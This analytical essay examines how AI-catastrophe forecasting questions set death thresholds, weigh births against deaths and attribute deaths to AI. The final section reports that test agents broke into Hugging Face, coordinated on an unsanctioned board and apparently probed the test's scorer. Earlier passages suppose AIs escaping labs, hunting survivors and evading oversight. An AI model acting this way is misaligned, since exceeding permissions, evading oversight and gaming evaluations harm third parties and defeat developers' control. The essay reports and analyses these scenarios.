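The case for survival rests on how many people would be left and how widely they would be spread. If half of humanity died but roads, buildings and power lines stayed intact, billions of survivors would have more equipment and stored food per person than before, and extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely. Life would be much harder if the infrastructure were also destroyed and several years of cold followed, but even if 99.99% of people died, 800,000 would remain. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction,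 a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

This argument depends on the groups' fates being independent, which they may not be if the thing that killed the first 95% is still at work. If a thousand groups of survivors each have an independent 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if there is a 5% chance that a lingering plague reaches every group and kills everyone, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are.

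A loss on this scale has one regional precedent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists brought new diseases in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The survivors have many millions of descendants, but lost most of their land and political independence to the colonists. Their case also can't show how a population would fare after a global collapse.

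Humanity could survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. Some people doubt that a pre-industrial world could industrialise again, because earlier generations have already burned the most accessible coal and oil, and the climate might be worse than it was the first time. But a 90% loss of population wouldn't make the whole world pre-industrial. Some regions would probably keep their power stations, and survivors would inherit books, machines and scrap metal. Some AI catastrophes might leave more industry than before, although it might not serve the survivors.

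Whether the 95% criterion has any special importance depends on this disagreement. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, reports that many people who care most about the very long-term future think humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction. On that view, a 95% loss is closer in importance to a 10% loss than to extinction, despite the name "near extinction". The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, chose to work both on extinction and on catastrophes that could kill a significant fraction of humanity without directly threatening extinction.

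### What forecasters expect after a collapse

The community forecast on Metaculus' 400 million question, *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021), was 29% at the start of October 2025, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 8% to 50%. Two weeks later, Metaculus listed it beside jzima's extinction question at 22%, still with 44 forecasters. In December 2024 it had been 30%, with 36 forecasters. A forecast from so few people can move several points when one or two of them change their minds, so 22% is best read as somewhere between a fifth and a third.

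That is much higher than the argument for survival would suggest, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Any disaster that kills everyone also takes the population below 400 million on the way down. Suppose that, out of a hundred possible disasters that cross the line, twenty kill everyone within a month and the other eighty leave between 100 and 399 million people, who all survive. The correct forecast would then be 20%, even though no group that survived a disaster later died out. We therefore can't tell from the forecast whether 400 million is a point of no return.

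In a follow-up Metaculus question, *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE*, forecasters assume a fall below 400 million without extinction in the next 20 years. The community forecast was 60.6% in June 2026, from 31 people, down from 75% in October 2025. Combining the 60.6% with the 22% chance of extinction within 20 years gives a 47% chance of a return to 5 billion by 3000 (0.78 × 0.606) and a 31% chance that humanity survives the first 20 years but doesn't reach 5 billion by then. Two small groups made these forecasts eight months apart, so the split is rough.

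The 31% isn't a forecast of permanent collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak and decline this century without any disaster, so a prosperous civilisation in the year 3000 might have 2 billion people. FRI has since tried to describe an "unrecoverable collapse" directly.

Forecasters do expect any recovery to be slow. Asked how long the population would take to get back above 1 billion after falling below 100 million, 56 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of about 1,300 years. This implies average growth of 0.18% a year. The world's population grew about five times as fast between 1800 and 2022, when it went from 1 billion to 8 billion. A new industrial revolution soon after the collapse would make recovery much quicker, so the typical forecaster seems to expect either a long wait for one or repeated setbacks.

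### How the cause moves the break

The medians in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey suggest that the importance of a death toll depends on what is doing the killing:

| Danger, before 2100 | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |

For a natural pandemic, the median estimate for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. For nuclear war it is a tenth, and for superintelligent AI the two medians are equal. Taken at face value, the equal medians suggest participants thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to treat the results with caution. The survey was informal, they left out people who didn't answer, and equal medians don't mean that each participant gave the same number twice.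 The participants also answered in 2008, long before modern AI systems existed.

Still, there is a good reason for the pattern. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* divides an extinction risk into three stages, in which it starts doing damage, grows into a global catastrophe, and then reaches everyone. At the last stage, humanity's defence is its resilience, which includes its stores, remote settlements and ability to adapt. A hostile AI could deliberately seek out the remaining survivors, unlike a virus or the cold after a nuclear war. An AI that was indifferent to people could also kill the last survivors, for example by altering the environment on a large scale for its own purposes.

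With such an AI, recovery could become impossible at any death toll, including one well below 10%, because the turning point would be the moment when people could no longer stop it. If the AI were a tool in a war between states, the survivors might still have a good chance of recovering from a loss of 10% or even 60%, so no single percentage can mark the break in both cases.

Extinction is the only threshold that marks a real break whatever the cause, and the 5,000 criterion is close enough to extinction to stand in for it. The 95% criterion covers losses after which permanent collapse becomes a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that the danger rises sharply at 95% rather than at 90% or 98%. The 10% criterion is a convention that makes forecasts about different dangers comparable and excludes disasters of a size that humanity has often survived. A threshold of 8% or 15% would have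 worked about as well.

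## What would have to happen for each threshold to be met?

A tenth of humanity is now about 830 million people. If a disaster killed that many at a steady pace over the next five years, Tamay's 10% question would still resolve "no", because births would make up for much of the loss. The number of deaths needed to meet the threshold depends on whether the resolver compares headcounts, adds up all deaths, or adds up only excess deaths, meaning those beyond what demographers expect in ordinary years.

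### How many deaths make a tenth?

The UN's *World Population Prospects* is the standard source for these sums. According to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter article about the UN's future, budget cuts delayed the next edition from 2026 to 2027, so the 2024 edition is still the latest. That edition's main projection for the world population in 2026 is 8,300.7 million, as shown in *All countries*, a table from France's institute for demographic studies (INED). StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024) lists the UN's births and deaths for every year up to 2100.

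In the five years from 1 July 2026, 664.6 million births and 331.2 million deaths are projected, counting half of the annual totals for 2026 and 2031. Without a disaster, the world would therefore gain 333.4 million people.

For the headcount to end up 10% lower, deaths have to exceed births by a tenth of the starting population:

total deaths = 0.10 × 8,300.7 + 664.6 = 1,494.7 million

Of these, 331.2 million would have happened anyway, which leaves 1,163.5 million excess deaths. The other two ways of counting need far fewer:

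| What the resolver counts | Calculation (millions) | Excess deaths needed | Share of today's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in headcount | 830.1 + 664.6 − 331.2 | 1,163.5 million | 14.0% |
| Excess deaths | 830.1 | 830.1 million | 10.0% |
| All deaths | 830.1 − 331.2 | 498.9 million | 6.0% |

INED's table lists 743 million people in Europe and 390 million in Northern America. Suppose all of them died on 1 July 2026 and the population elsewhere changed as the UN projects. Because births would outnumber deaths, the rest of the world would add about 340 million people by the middle of 2031. The world total would then be roughly 7.5 billion, only 9.5% below where it started, which would just miss the threshold on a literal reading of Tamay's title. Starting the five-year period earlier wouldn't meet the threshold either, because the world population was also growing before 2026.

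The companion question's looser wording, "5 years or less", avoids that result, because 830 million sudden deaths would then be enough. A disaster that kills steadily over the whole five years would still have to kill about 1.16 billion people.

Counting all deaths is the strangest of the three methods, though some summaries of the criteria literally describe it. The XPT's question about catastrophe from any cause is often shortened to more than 10% of humans dying within five years, which would include deaths from old age. According to the UN's figures, 237.9 million people died between 1950 and 1954, or 9.5% of the 2.49 billion alive in 1950, yet few people would call those years a near-catastrophe. Death rates were higher still for most of history, so a resolver who counted every death would have found a catastrophe in almost any five years before the twentieth century. Karger avoids the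 problem in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris by speaking only of deaths that a risk leads to.

### What if births don't hold up?

The figure of 1.16 billion assumes that people keep having children at the rate the UN projects, which is unlikely during the worst disaster on record. World births fell from 106.0 million in 1957 to 101.0 million in 1961, during China's Great Leap Forward famine, then rose to 119.8 million in 1963. That famine struck a single country, so a worldwide disaster could plausibly reduce births much more.

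A 10% fall in population requires fewer excess deaths if births also fall. If births halved for the whole five years, they would total 332.3 million, almost equal to the 331.2 million ordinary deaths, and the 10% fall would require 831 million excess deaths. If births stopped completely, it would require 499 million. The requirement therefore lies between about half a billion and 1.2 billion excess deaths, depending on how far births fall.

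For a sudden disaster, the figure is near the top of that range. Suppose the disaster kills the same share of every age group on the first day, and the survivors then have children and die at the projected rates, so their number grows by 4.0% over five years. For the population to end the five years at 90% of its starting size, the disaster must leave 0.9 / 1.040, or 86.5%, of people alive, which means killing about 1.12 billion.

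A 10% fall in headcount would also take a smaller share of excess deaths late in the century. The UN projects that deaths will overtake births in 2084 and that the population will shrink from then on. For the years 2096 to 2100 it projects 554.7 million births and 611.8 million deaths in a world of about 10.2 billion. A 10% fall would then need around 965 million excess deaths, or 9.4% of the population, compared with 14% today. A disaster that steadily killed 10% of humanity beyond the usual deaths would reduce the headcount by about 6% if it began now and by about 10.6% if it began in 2096, so Tamay's question would resolve to "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. The question is therefore slightly easier to satisfy for a forecaster who puts most of the danger late in the century than for one who expects trouble by 2030.

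### How much harder are 95% and 5,000?

Spread evenly over five years, the 1,494.7 million deaths needed for a 10% fall in population come to about 820,000 a day. The UN's figure for 2026 is 174,000 a day, so more than four times as many people as usual would have to die every day for five years.

The other two thresholds are harder to picture, but comparing steady rates of decline may help. The world's population is growing by 0.83% a year, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

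| Criterion | Steady yearly fall that just meets it |
|---|---|
| 10% within 5 years | 2.1% |
| 95% within 25 years | 11.3% |
| Below 5,000 by the end of 2099, starting in mid-2026 | 17.7% |

If the population kept falling at the slowest rate that meets the 10% criterion, it would take about 680 years to drop below 5,000. So a disaster can meet the 10% criterion and continue for generations without bringing humanity close to extinction.

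Asia has 4.9 billion people, so a war or famine confined to its most populous parts could in principle kill a tenth of humanity. No regional disaster can satisfy the 95% or 5,000 criterion.

### Would any past disaster have counted?

In a 2023 post about the XPT's results, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that it is "unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify" under the 10% criterion. By his figures, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over a few decades.

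The table compares the Black Death with three disasters of the past century or so. The first three tolls are rough because historians' estimates differ widely and nobody was counting the world's population in the fourteenth century. The last column applies each share to today's 8.3 billion people, for comparison with a tenth of them, or 830 million.

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of world population | Duration | Same share today |
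|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 75–90 million | 17–20% | About 5 years in Europe, decades worldwide | 1.4–1.7 billion |
| 1918 influenza | 17–100 million | 1–6% | About 2 years | 80–460 million |
| Second World War | 70–85 million | 3–4% | 6 years | 250–310 million |
| Covid-19 | 17 million | 0.2% | 3 years | 18 million |

Covid-19 is the only pandemic with good data. Annual deaths worldwide rose by about half a million a year between 2015 and 2019, and if that trend had continued, about 178 million people would have died from 2020 to 2022. The UN's count is 195.6 million, an excess of 17.4 million. There were 400.6 million births in those three years, so the world's population still grew by 205 million. A 10% fall in population would require 1.16 billion excess deaths within five years, the toll of about 67 pandemics as deadly as Covid.

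The 1918 influenza was much worse relative to population, and most of its victims died within a few months. Even so, the highest estimate, 100 million deaths, is well under a tenth of the 1.8 billion people then alive. A five-year window starting in late 1914 would also include most of the First World War, which killed perhaps 20 million people, but the combined toll would still be only about 7%. The Second World War lasted longer than five years and killed less than 4% of the world's population, even counting the famines and epidemics that came with it.

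It is harder to say whether the Black Death would have counted, and Alexander's "few decades" may not settle the question. The plague was slow to cross Eurasia, but it killed most of its European victims between 1347 and 1351, almost exactly one five-year window. Estimates of Europe's losses run from a third of the population to 60%. If Europe had about 80 million people and the world about 440 million, Europe's dead alone made up 6% to 11% of humanity. The plague struck the Middle East and North Africa in the same years, and including their dead may well bring the total above 10%. Medieval populations grew very slowly, so births would have offset few of the deaths, and the fall in population was nearly the same as the number of excess deaths.

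The Black Death is the one plausible precedent for the 10% criterion in the past thousand years, and whether it qualifies depends on medieval records that nobody can check. [Re]Group's article calls it the last significant fall in the world's population. Genghis Khan's conquests seem less likely to qualify. If they killed 20% of humanity at a steady rate over two decades, the loss in any five years was a little over 5%.

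Forecasters can estimate how often a pandemic kills 1% of humanity by looking at past plagues, and Alexander puts the historical rate at about 25% per century. There are almost no past cases of a 10% population loss in five years, from any cause, so forecasters have to rely on arguments about what new technology could do.

### Losses that take too long

Because the criterion has a five-year window, the same death toll can meet it or miss it depending on how quickly the deaths occur. A 10% fall between 2026 and 2031 would take at least 1,163.5 million excess deaths. If those deaths were instead spread evenly over ten years, the world's population would fall by about 520 million, or 6.2%, because the UN projects 645 million more births than ordinary deaths over that decade. No five-year period within the decade would show a fall of much more than 3%, so Tamay's question would resolve to "no".

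Without a time window, the question would count ordinary population decline along with disasters, and such decline is no longer a remote possibility. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by the end of the century. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population stable in the long run. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, a news report on the paper, gives their estimates as at most 2.19 children per woman against a replacement rate of about 2.20, a gap they acknowledge is well within measurement error. If current trends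 continue, they expect the population to peak earlier than the UN projects, at about 9 billion around 2056.

*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cites the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, in which the world's population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. That 21% fall is about twice the 10% threshold, and it would not require anyone to die early. But it averages only about 2.5% every five years, so the 10% question would correctly exclude it. Without the words "during any period of 5 years", the question would resolve to "yes" under this scenario because people chose to have smaller families.

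The window also excludes a much worse kind of decline. If nobody could have children from tomorrow, whether because of a disease, a pollutant or a deliberate act, humanity would die out unless someone found a cure. But over the next five years the population would shrink only by the ordinary deaths, or 4.0%. The five-year loss would grow as the remaining people aged, and on the UN's projected deaths it would reach 10% some time in the 2060s, around four decades after births stopped. This slightly overestimates the losses, because the projections include deaths among people not yet born.

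The extinction thresholds would take even longer to reach. People born in 2026 would be 74 in 2100, and many of them would still be alive, along with some people born earlier. Hundreds of millions of people would be left, far more than 5,000, so every extinction question with a 2100 deadline would resolve to "no" even though humanity would eventually die out. A forecaster who thought an AI might sterilise people instead of killing them would have to give the XPT's extinction question a low probability.

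### Counting people who never existed

Stralor's Manifold question *Will climate change decimate humans before 2050?* counts missing births as losses. It can resolve to "yes" if climate disasters and their knock-on effects cause a 10% reduction in humans, whether through deaths, lower fertility, or a population that replaces itself more slowly than expected. Stralor measures everything except extraordinary deaths mainly against the UN's 2022 projection, which had 9.7 billion people in 2050 and 2.1 births per woman.

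This question compares the world's population with what it would otherwise have been, while Tamay's compares it with its level five years earlier. Ten percent below 9.7 billion is 8.73 billion, over 400 million more people than are alive today. In principle, the question could resolve to "yes" in a year when the world's population was at an all-time high and no famine or flood had killed an unusual number of people. It also has no five-year window, so losses that build up slowly until 2050 all count.

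The drawback is that the answer depends on the quality of a forecast. Qazinform reports a peak of 8.95 billion in the low scenario, nearly 8% below Stralor's baseline for 2050. That scenario assumes low birth rates, so ordinary social change could produce most of a 10% "reduction". The UN also cut its projection for 2100 from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition. A question about 2100 that used the older baseline would have come close to its threshold because of that 9% revision alone.

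Stralor allows for some of this. The projections are "not the defining point of truth" if better analysis appears, and Stralor notes that they already take some climate trends into account. Only losses caused by climate change would count, which should rule out a fall in births for other reasons. But someone would still have to estimate how many babies people would have had without climate change, and it isn't obvious whether climate change would raise or lower births. One trader pointed out that people usually have fewer children as their countries get richer, so economic damage from climate change might increase births.

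Another trader asked what would happen if the population were 12% below the trend in 2049 and experts couldn't agree on why. Stralor expected that scientists could link particular events to particular losses, as they had for Covid, but said the question would probably resolve to "no" if the causes were a messy mixture.

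## When does a death toll count as caused by AI?

The causes of an AI disaster are likely to be as mixed as those of a climate disaster, because an AI system can kill only through weapons, machines, pathogens or people. Once resolvers have established that 830 million people are dead, they still have to use the question's attribution clause to decide whether the deaths count as caused by AI. The best-known clauses, from the Ragnarök series and the XPT, are each about a sentence long, and they lead to different resolutions for some of the disasters people worry about most.

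### "Principally" and "but for"

The Ragnarök question on AI covers a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". "Principally" means AI has to be the main cause, so a resolver must weigh it against other causes. "Deployment" suggests someone has put the system to use. The AI doesn't have to act by itself, although "failure-mode" in the title implies that something went wrong with it. The community forecast on Metaculus was 25% in June 2026, down from about 40% in early 2025.

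In the XPT, FRI told forecasters to count a disaster if AI was its direct or proximate cause. Lawyers call a cause "proximate" when it is close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it. FRI included events that would not have happened, or would have been "extremely unlikely", "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the previous year. The Metaculus question by lbiii uses the same test. McCaslin and colleagues used the shorter phrase "a proximate cause", where "a" allows for other causes.

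The but-for test comes from negligence law, where a court asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. Bavli (2018), in *Counterfactual Causation*, describes the usual objection that the test seems to fail when two forces each suffice to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, neither fire passes the test, because the other would have burned the house down anyway.

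Massachusetts used a "substantial contributing factor" test for cases with several defendants until its highest court turned to the but-for test. According to the Boston Bar Association's *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, two justices objected to the change because the old test focuses on what the parties did, while the but-for test considers what might have happened. FRI's clause requires AI's involvement to be both substantial and necessary, which combines the two ideas.

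Neither clause passes the clairvoyance test. The but-for clause depends on what would have happened without the AI, so even a clairvoyant who knew every message between a terrorist and a chatbot would have to ask how the question writer wants to estimate what the terrorist would have managed alone. To apply "principally", she would have to ask how to weigh the chatbot's help against the terrorist's intentions.

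### Four disasters under both clauses

If an AI system seized control of factories and killed two billion people because they were in its way, the deaths would count under both clauses, with the possible exception of a case where the system had escaped from a laboratory during testing. Nobody would have deployed that system in the ordinary sense, so an administrator who read the Ragnarök question literally could resolve it to "no". Most administrators wouldn't, but people who fear losing control of AI often have this kind of accident in mind. FRI's clause doesn't mention deployment, so the problem doesn't arise in the XPT.

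Suppose a small group uses a chatbot to design a virus that kills a billion people. Under the XPT clause, the deaths count if the group could not have made the virus without AI, but not if its members were experienced virologists who would have succeeded anyway, even if the chatbot gave them exactly the same help. Under the Ragnarök clause, a resolver who considers the killers the principal cause of the deaths would answer "no" in both cases.

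Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur in under three months. A commenter, apparently the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that this seemed most likely to happen if somebody used an AI short of superintelligence to create a pandemic, and asked whether that would "even count".

Faulty advice is harder to judge. Suppose an AI early-warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, a president believes it and fires, and the war and the famine that follow kill 15% of humanity. The deaths count under the XPT clause if the war would not have happened without the AI's mistake. But if the two countries were already days away from war, or a conventional radar had raised the same false alarm, the war would have happened anyway and the deaths would not pass the but-for test. Under the Ragnarök clause, one administrator might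 blame the software because it failed, and another might blame the president or the policy of firing on a warning.

FRI's one-year limit runs back from "the event", which is also ambiguous when a famine follows the war. If the event is the war, the false alarm came minutes before it and falls within the limit. If the event is the loss of a tenth of humanity, which might take until the third year of famine, the false alarm came too early.

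Suppose an AI system designs a new weapon in 2050, and an army builds it and uses it in 2053 without further help from AI. The but-for part of FRI's clause can't cover this, because AI's involvement ended more than a year before the attack. Someone could still argue that the design was a proximate cause, but the one-year limit suggests that FRI didn't mean the term to reach back so far. The Ragnarök clause has no time limit, but a resolver would probably regard the army's decision as the principal cause. If the army had used the weapon eleven months after the AI designed it, the XPT answer could change to "yes", while the Ragnarök answer would probably stay the same.

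| Disaster | Ragnarök series | XPT | Other heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills on its own initiative | Yes, unless nobody had deployed it | Yes | None |
| Human uses AI to design a pathogen | Probably no | Yes, if impossible without AI in the past year | Engineered pathogens |
| Nuclear war on faulty AI advice | Unclear | Yes, if there would otherwise have been no war | Nuclear weapons |
| AI-designed weapon used three years later | Probably no | Probably no | Depends on the weapon |

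### One event under two headings

A catastrophe can have many but-for causes but only one principal cause. For any single catastrophe, the Ragnarök forecasts for AI, nuclear war and the other causes should therefore add up to about 100%. The XPT's headings can overlap because the same catastrophe can count under more than one. A forecaster might give a 3% chance to an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, expect two-thirds of such pandemics to need AI, and give a 2% chance to AI catastrophes of every other kind. She should then answer 3% for pathogens and 4% for AI (2% from pandemics and 2% from other catastrophes). Those answers add up to 7%, although she believes the chance of either is 5%.

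Other lists of risks also have overlapping categories. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists one category covering deception, weapons development, cyber offences and misalignment, at 21.5%, and another for people using AI to develop weapons or commit cyberattacks, at 21%. An AI-designed pathogen could plausibly go into either. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, listed the chance that AI kills at least a million people (9.7%) separately from war. One member thought it more likely than not that the United States and China would fight within ten years. If AI advice helped start such a war, it might count under both.

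In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey of May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of a 10% catastrophe to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others considered the routes without AI substantial risks too.

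FRI's survey referred to catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, which should limit the effect of entanglement. A but-for test alone would count any disaster that wouldn't have unfolded as it did without AI. Once armies, hospitals and power grids can't run without AI, that would include most disasters, so the forecasters who stressed entanglement would be right almost by definition. The XPT clause avoids this only because it requires "substantial" involvement. FRI's one-year limit wouldn't help, since AI would be involved every day. Some of the disagreement about AI's share may therefore be about what forecasters count as caused by AI.

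### Human orders and human negligence

Questions with lower thresholds need more detailed attribution clauses, because disasters that kill a hundred or a thousand people are common enough that someone will have to resolve these questions soon. Question writers mostly want to measure what AI does by itself, so they exclude some deaths for which people share the blame, but they differ on which ones.

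Manifold has a series of markets on AI disasters, with thresholds from 100 deaths upwards. Plagues, wars and financial crises become rarer in a fairly regular pattern as they get larger. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck explains that he wanted the market prices to show whether AI disasters follow that pattern or jump from a few deaths to everyone. Each market counts deaths from a single source, such as one glitch or attack. The rules in Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* require the AI to have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. They exclude cases where the AI was correctly following the orders of an authorised human.

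These markets would resolve "no" if an air force destroyed a city with autonomous drones, but could resolve "yes" if a criminal hijacked the same drones, because nobody had authorised the criminal. Scrooge McDuck hasn't decided how to resolve them if a laboratory uses AI to design a bioweapon that escapes. A clear mistake by the staff or a poor safety record at the laboratory would count against calling it an AI disaster, while evidence that AI made the pathogen more infectious or virulent would count in favour. Scrooge McDuck calls such large ambiguities "shameful" for a market maker, and considers synthetic plagues a massive risk.

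The Manifold user OlegEterevsky judges whether AI caused an incident by who planned it. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. An incident counts if a human tells an AI to cause a disaster and the AI works out how, but not if the AI serves only as a research assistant. A terrorist attack with an ordinary bomb built with ChatGPT's help would not count, since the terrorists could have used a manual, but an attack with a much more powerful bomb invented by a chatbot would.

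Some writers exclude human use of AI more broadly. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which sets a threshold of at least 1 million deaths, excludes every death that results from a human decision in which AI was merely a tool, including in war. By contrast, Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, based on a definition from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, counts the misuse of AI, including AI weapons, if it was a primary cause. One trader, citing the war in Ukraine, thought AI weapons would likely kill more than a thousand people within ten years. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* holds the AI's developer responsible even when other people use the AI as a tool, unless its role was trivial.

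Question writers disagree just as much about negligence. Two Metaculus questions cover an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. They require that an AI system behave unexpectedly and that the disaster not result from human orders or negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system properly. By contrast, when a trader described an incident in which people had skipped the regular checks their contract required, OlegEterevsky called it "a clear YES".

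Suppose an AI-designed bridge that no engineer checked collapses and kills 1,200 people. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini used nearly this example in the question reproduced as Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. He counts deaths within three days if AI was their primary cause, meaning roughly that it was legally or morally at fault. This collapse would count, but if an engineer had approved the design, the engineer would be at fault. Under the Metaculus rule, however, the missing review might itself be the negligence that makes the answer "no".

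Under the "rogue AI" rules, blame also shifts from the AI to operators who knew about a risk and ignored it. Oddly, the more clearly a developer's own tests had shown a system to be dangerous, the harder it would be for the deaths to count.

### Dollars and deaths

Most of these questions can also resolve on money, so it matters which losses count. In early 2025, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model cut the value of technology shares by roughly $1 trillion, though nothing had malfunctioned. OlegEterevsky generally excludes stock market swings, such as a fall in a company's shares after its chatbot gives an embarrassing answer, or a crash that soon reverses. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, on damages above $100 million in 2026, counts economic harm from market disruptions if it is directly attributable to the AI's uncontrolled behaviour. Its background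 text mentions a single wrong chatbot answer that erased $100 billion in shareholder value within hours.

Where a question has two thresholds, dividing the dollars by the deaths shows which one an incident is likelier to reach first.

| Question | Threshold | Deadline | Forecast | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | $2 billion |
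| Metaculus, malfunction | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 25% | $200 million |
| Metaculus, malfunction | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 75% | $10 million |
| Manifold, OlegEterevsky | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | 71% | $10 million |
| Manifold, Carlini | 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in 3 days | By 2027 | 15% | $1 million |
| Manifold, deaths or damage | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Before 2030 | 32% | $100,000 |

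The damage-to-death ratio in the last column varies by a factor of 20,000. At $2 billion per death, a single airliner crash could resolve FRI's question to "yes" with far less than $100 billion in damage. At $100,000 per death, the million-death question is mostly about economic damage. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so a comparable AI accident would resolve that question to "yes" with less than 0.2% of a million deaths. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the same death and damage figures as examples of a catastrophe, and adds civilisation-scale intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts in that study gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes.

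Metaculus's two *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* questions also show the effect of the monetary damage threshold. Their forecasts are 50 points apart, but we can't infer from that gap how much less likely forecasters think 1,000 deaths are than 100, because the death threshold rises tenfold while the damage threshold rises two-hundredfold. In December 2024, the question with the lower thresholds had 135 forecasters and the other had 36.

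FRI's panel seems less worried. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a 25% chance that, if it happens, it happens by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. FRI's death threshold is half that of the lower Metaculus question, so Metaculus forecasters must either expect costly accidents that kill few people or be much more worried than FRI's experts. The experts and superforecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks.

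Scrooge McDuck's series has no money threshold. In April 2025, traders put the chance of an AI disaster before 2040 at:

| Deaths, at least | Price |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% |

The series goes on to 18% for 10 million deaths, 16% for 100 million and 7% for a billion. The prices fall at every step, and the price for a billion deaths is less than a tenth of the price for 100. They would be almost level if traders expected AI disasters to jump from a few deaths to everyone. The "rogue AI" market, which has stricter exclusions, gave 15% for a million deaths before 2040, 10 points below the series' price. That gap is not a reliable estimate of the probability of disasters in which people share the blame, because only a handful of traders set these prices. In a version of the series that ended in 2029, 10,000 deaths once traded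 at 56% and 1,000 deaths at 55%, even though any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

The rules for adding up deaths also differ. The "rogue AI" market combines deaths from different AI systems if they occur within 365 days. The market on AI taking the blame for 1,000 deaths requires one incident or a linked chain of incidents, but its creator later said that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would accumulate, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. A fleet that killed 120 people a year would reach 1,000 in a little over eight years, but it would not meet Carlini's threshold, which requires 1,000 deaths in three days.

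### The Hugging Face breach

A real case for these clauses arose between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

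The breach easily meets the behavioural conditions of the loss-of-control market. Its creator requires the AI to act in ways its developers didn't intend, evade human oversight or behave autonomously in harmful ways, and the agents did all of these. OpenAI had set up the test, but the agents went beyond it, so the exclusions for human misuse and for systems working as designed don't apply. The public reports satisfy the documentation requirement. The remaining condition is more than $100 million in quantifiable damage directly attributable to the AI. METR investigated conduct rather than losses, and the market can't resolve to "yes" without a credible estimate of the losses. In April, before the breach, traders had put the chance of a "yes" at 22%.

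The breach can't satisfy any of the death thresholds, since it was a computer intrusion and nobody has linked a death to it. The 1,000-death market also covers only deployed systems "actually used in the real world", and these agents were taking part in a test, although they damaged a real company. The same objection would apply to the word "deployment" in the Ragnarök clause if a far more capable system escaped in the same way and killed a tenth of humanity.

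A small difference in wording has already excluded one event from a forecasting question. FRI asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. FRI ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released.

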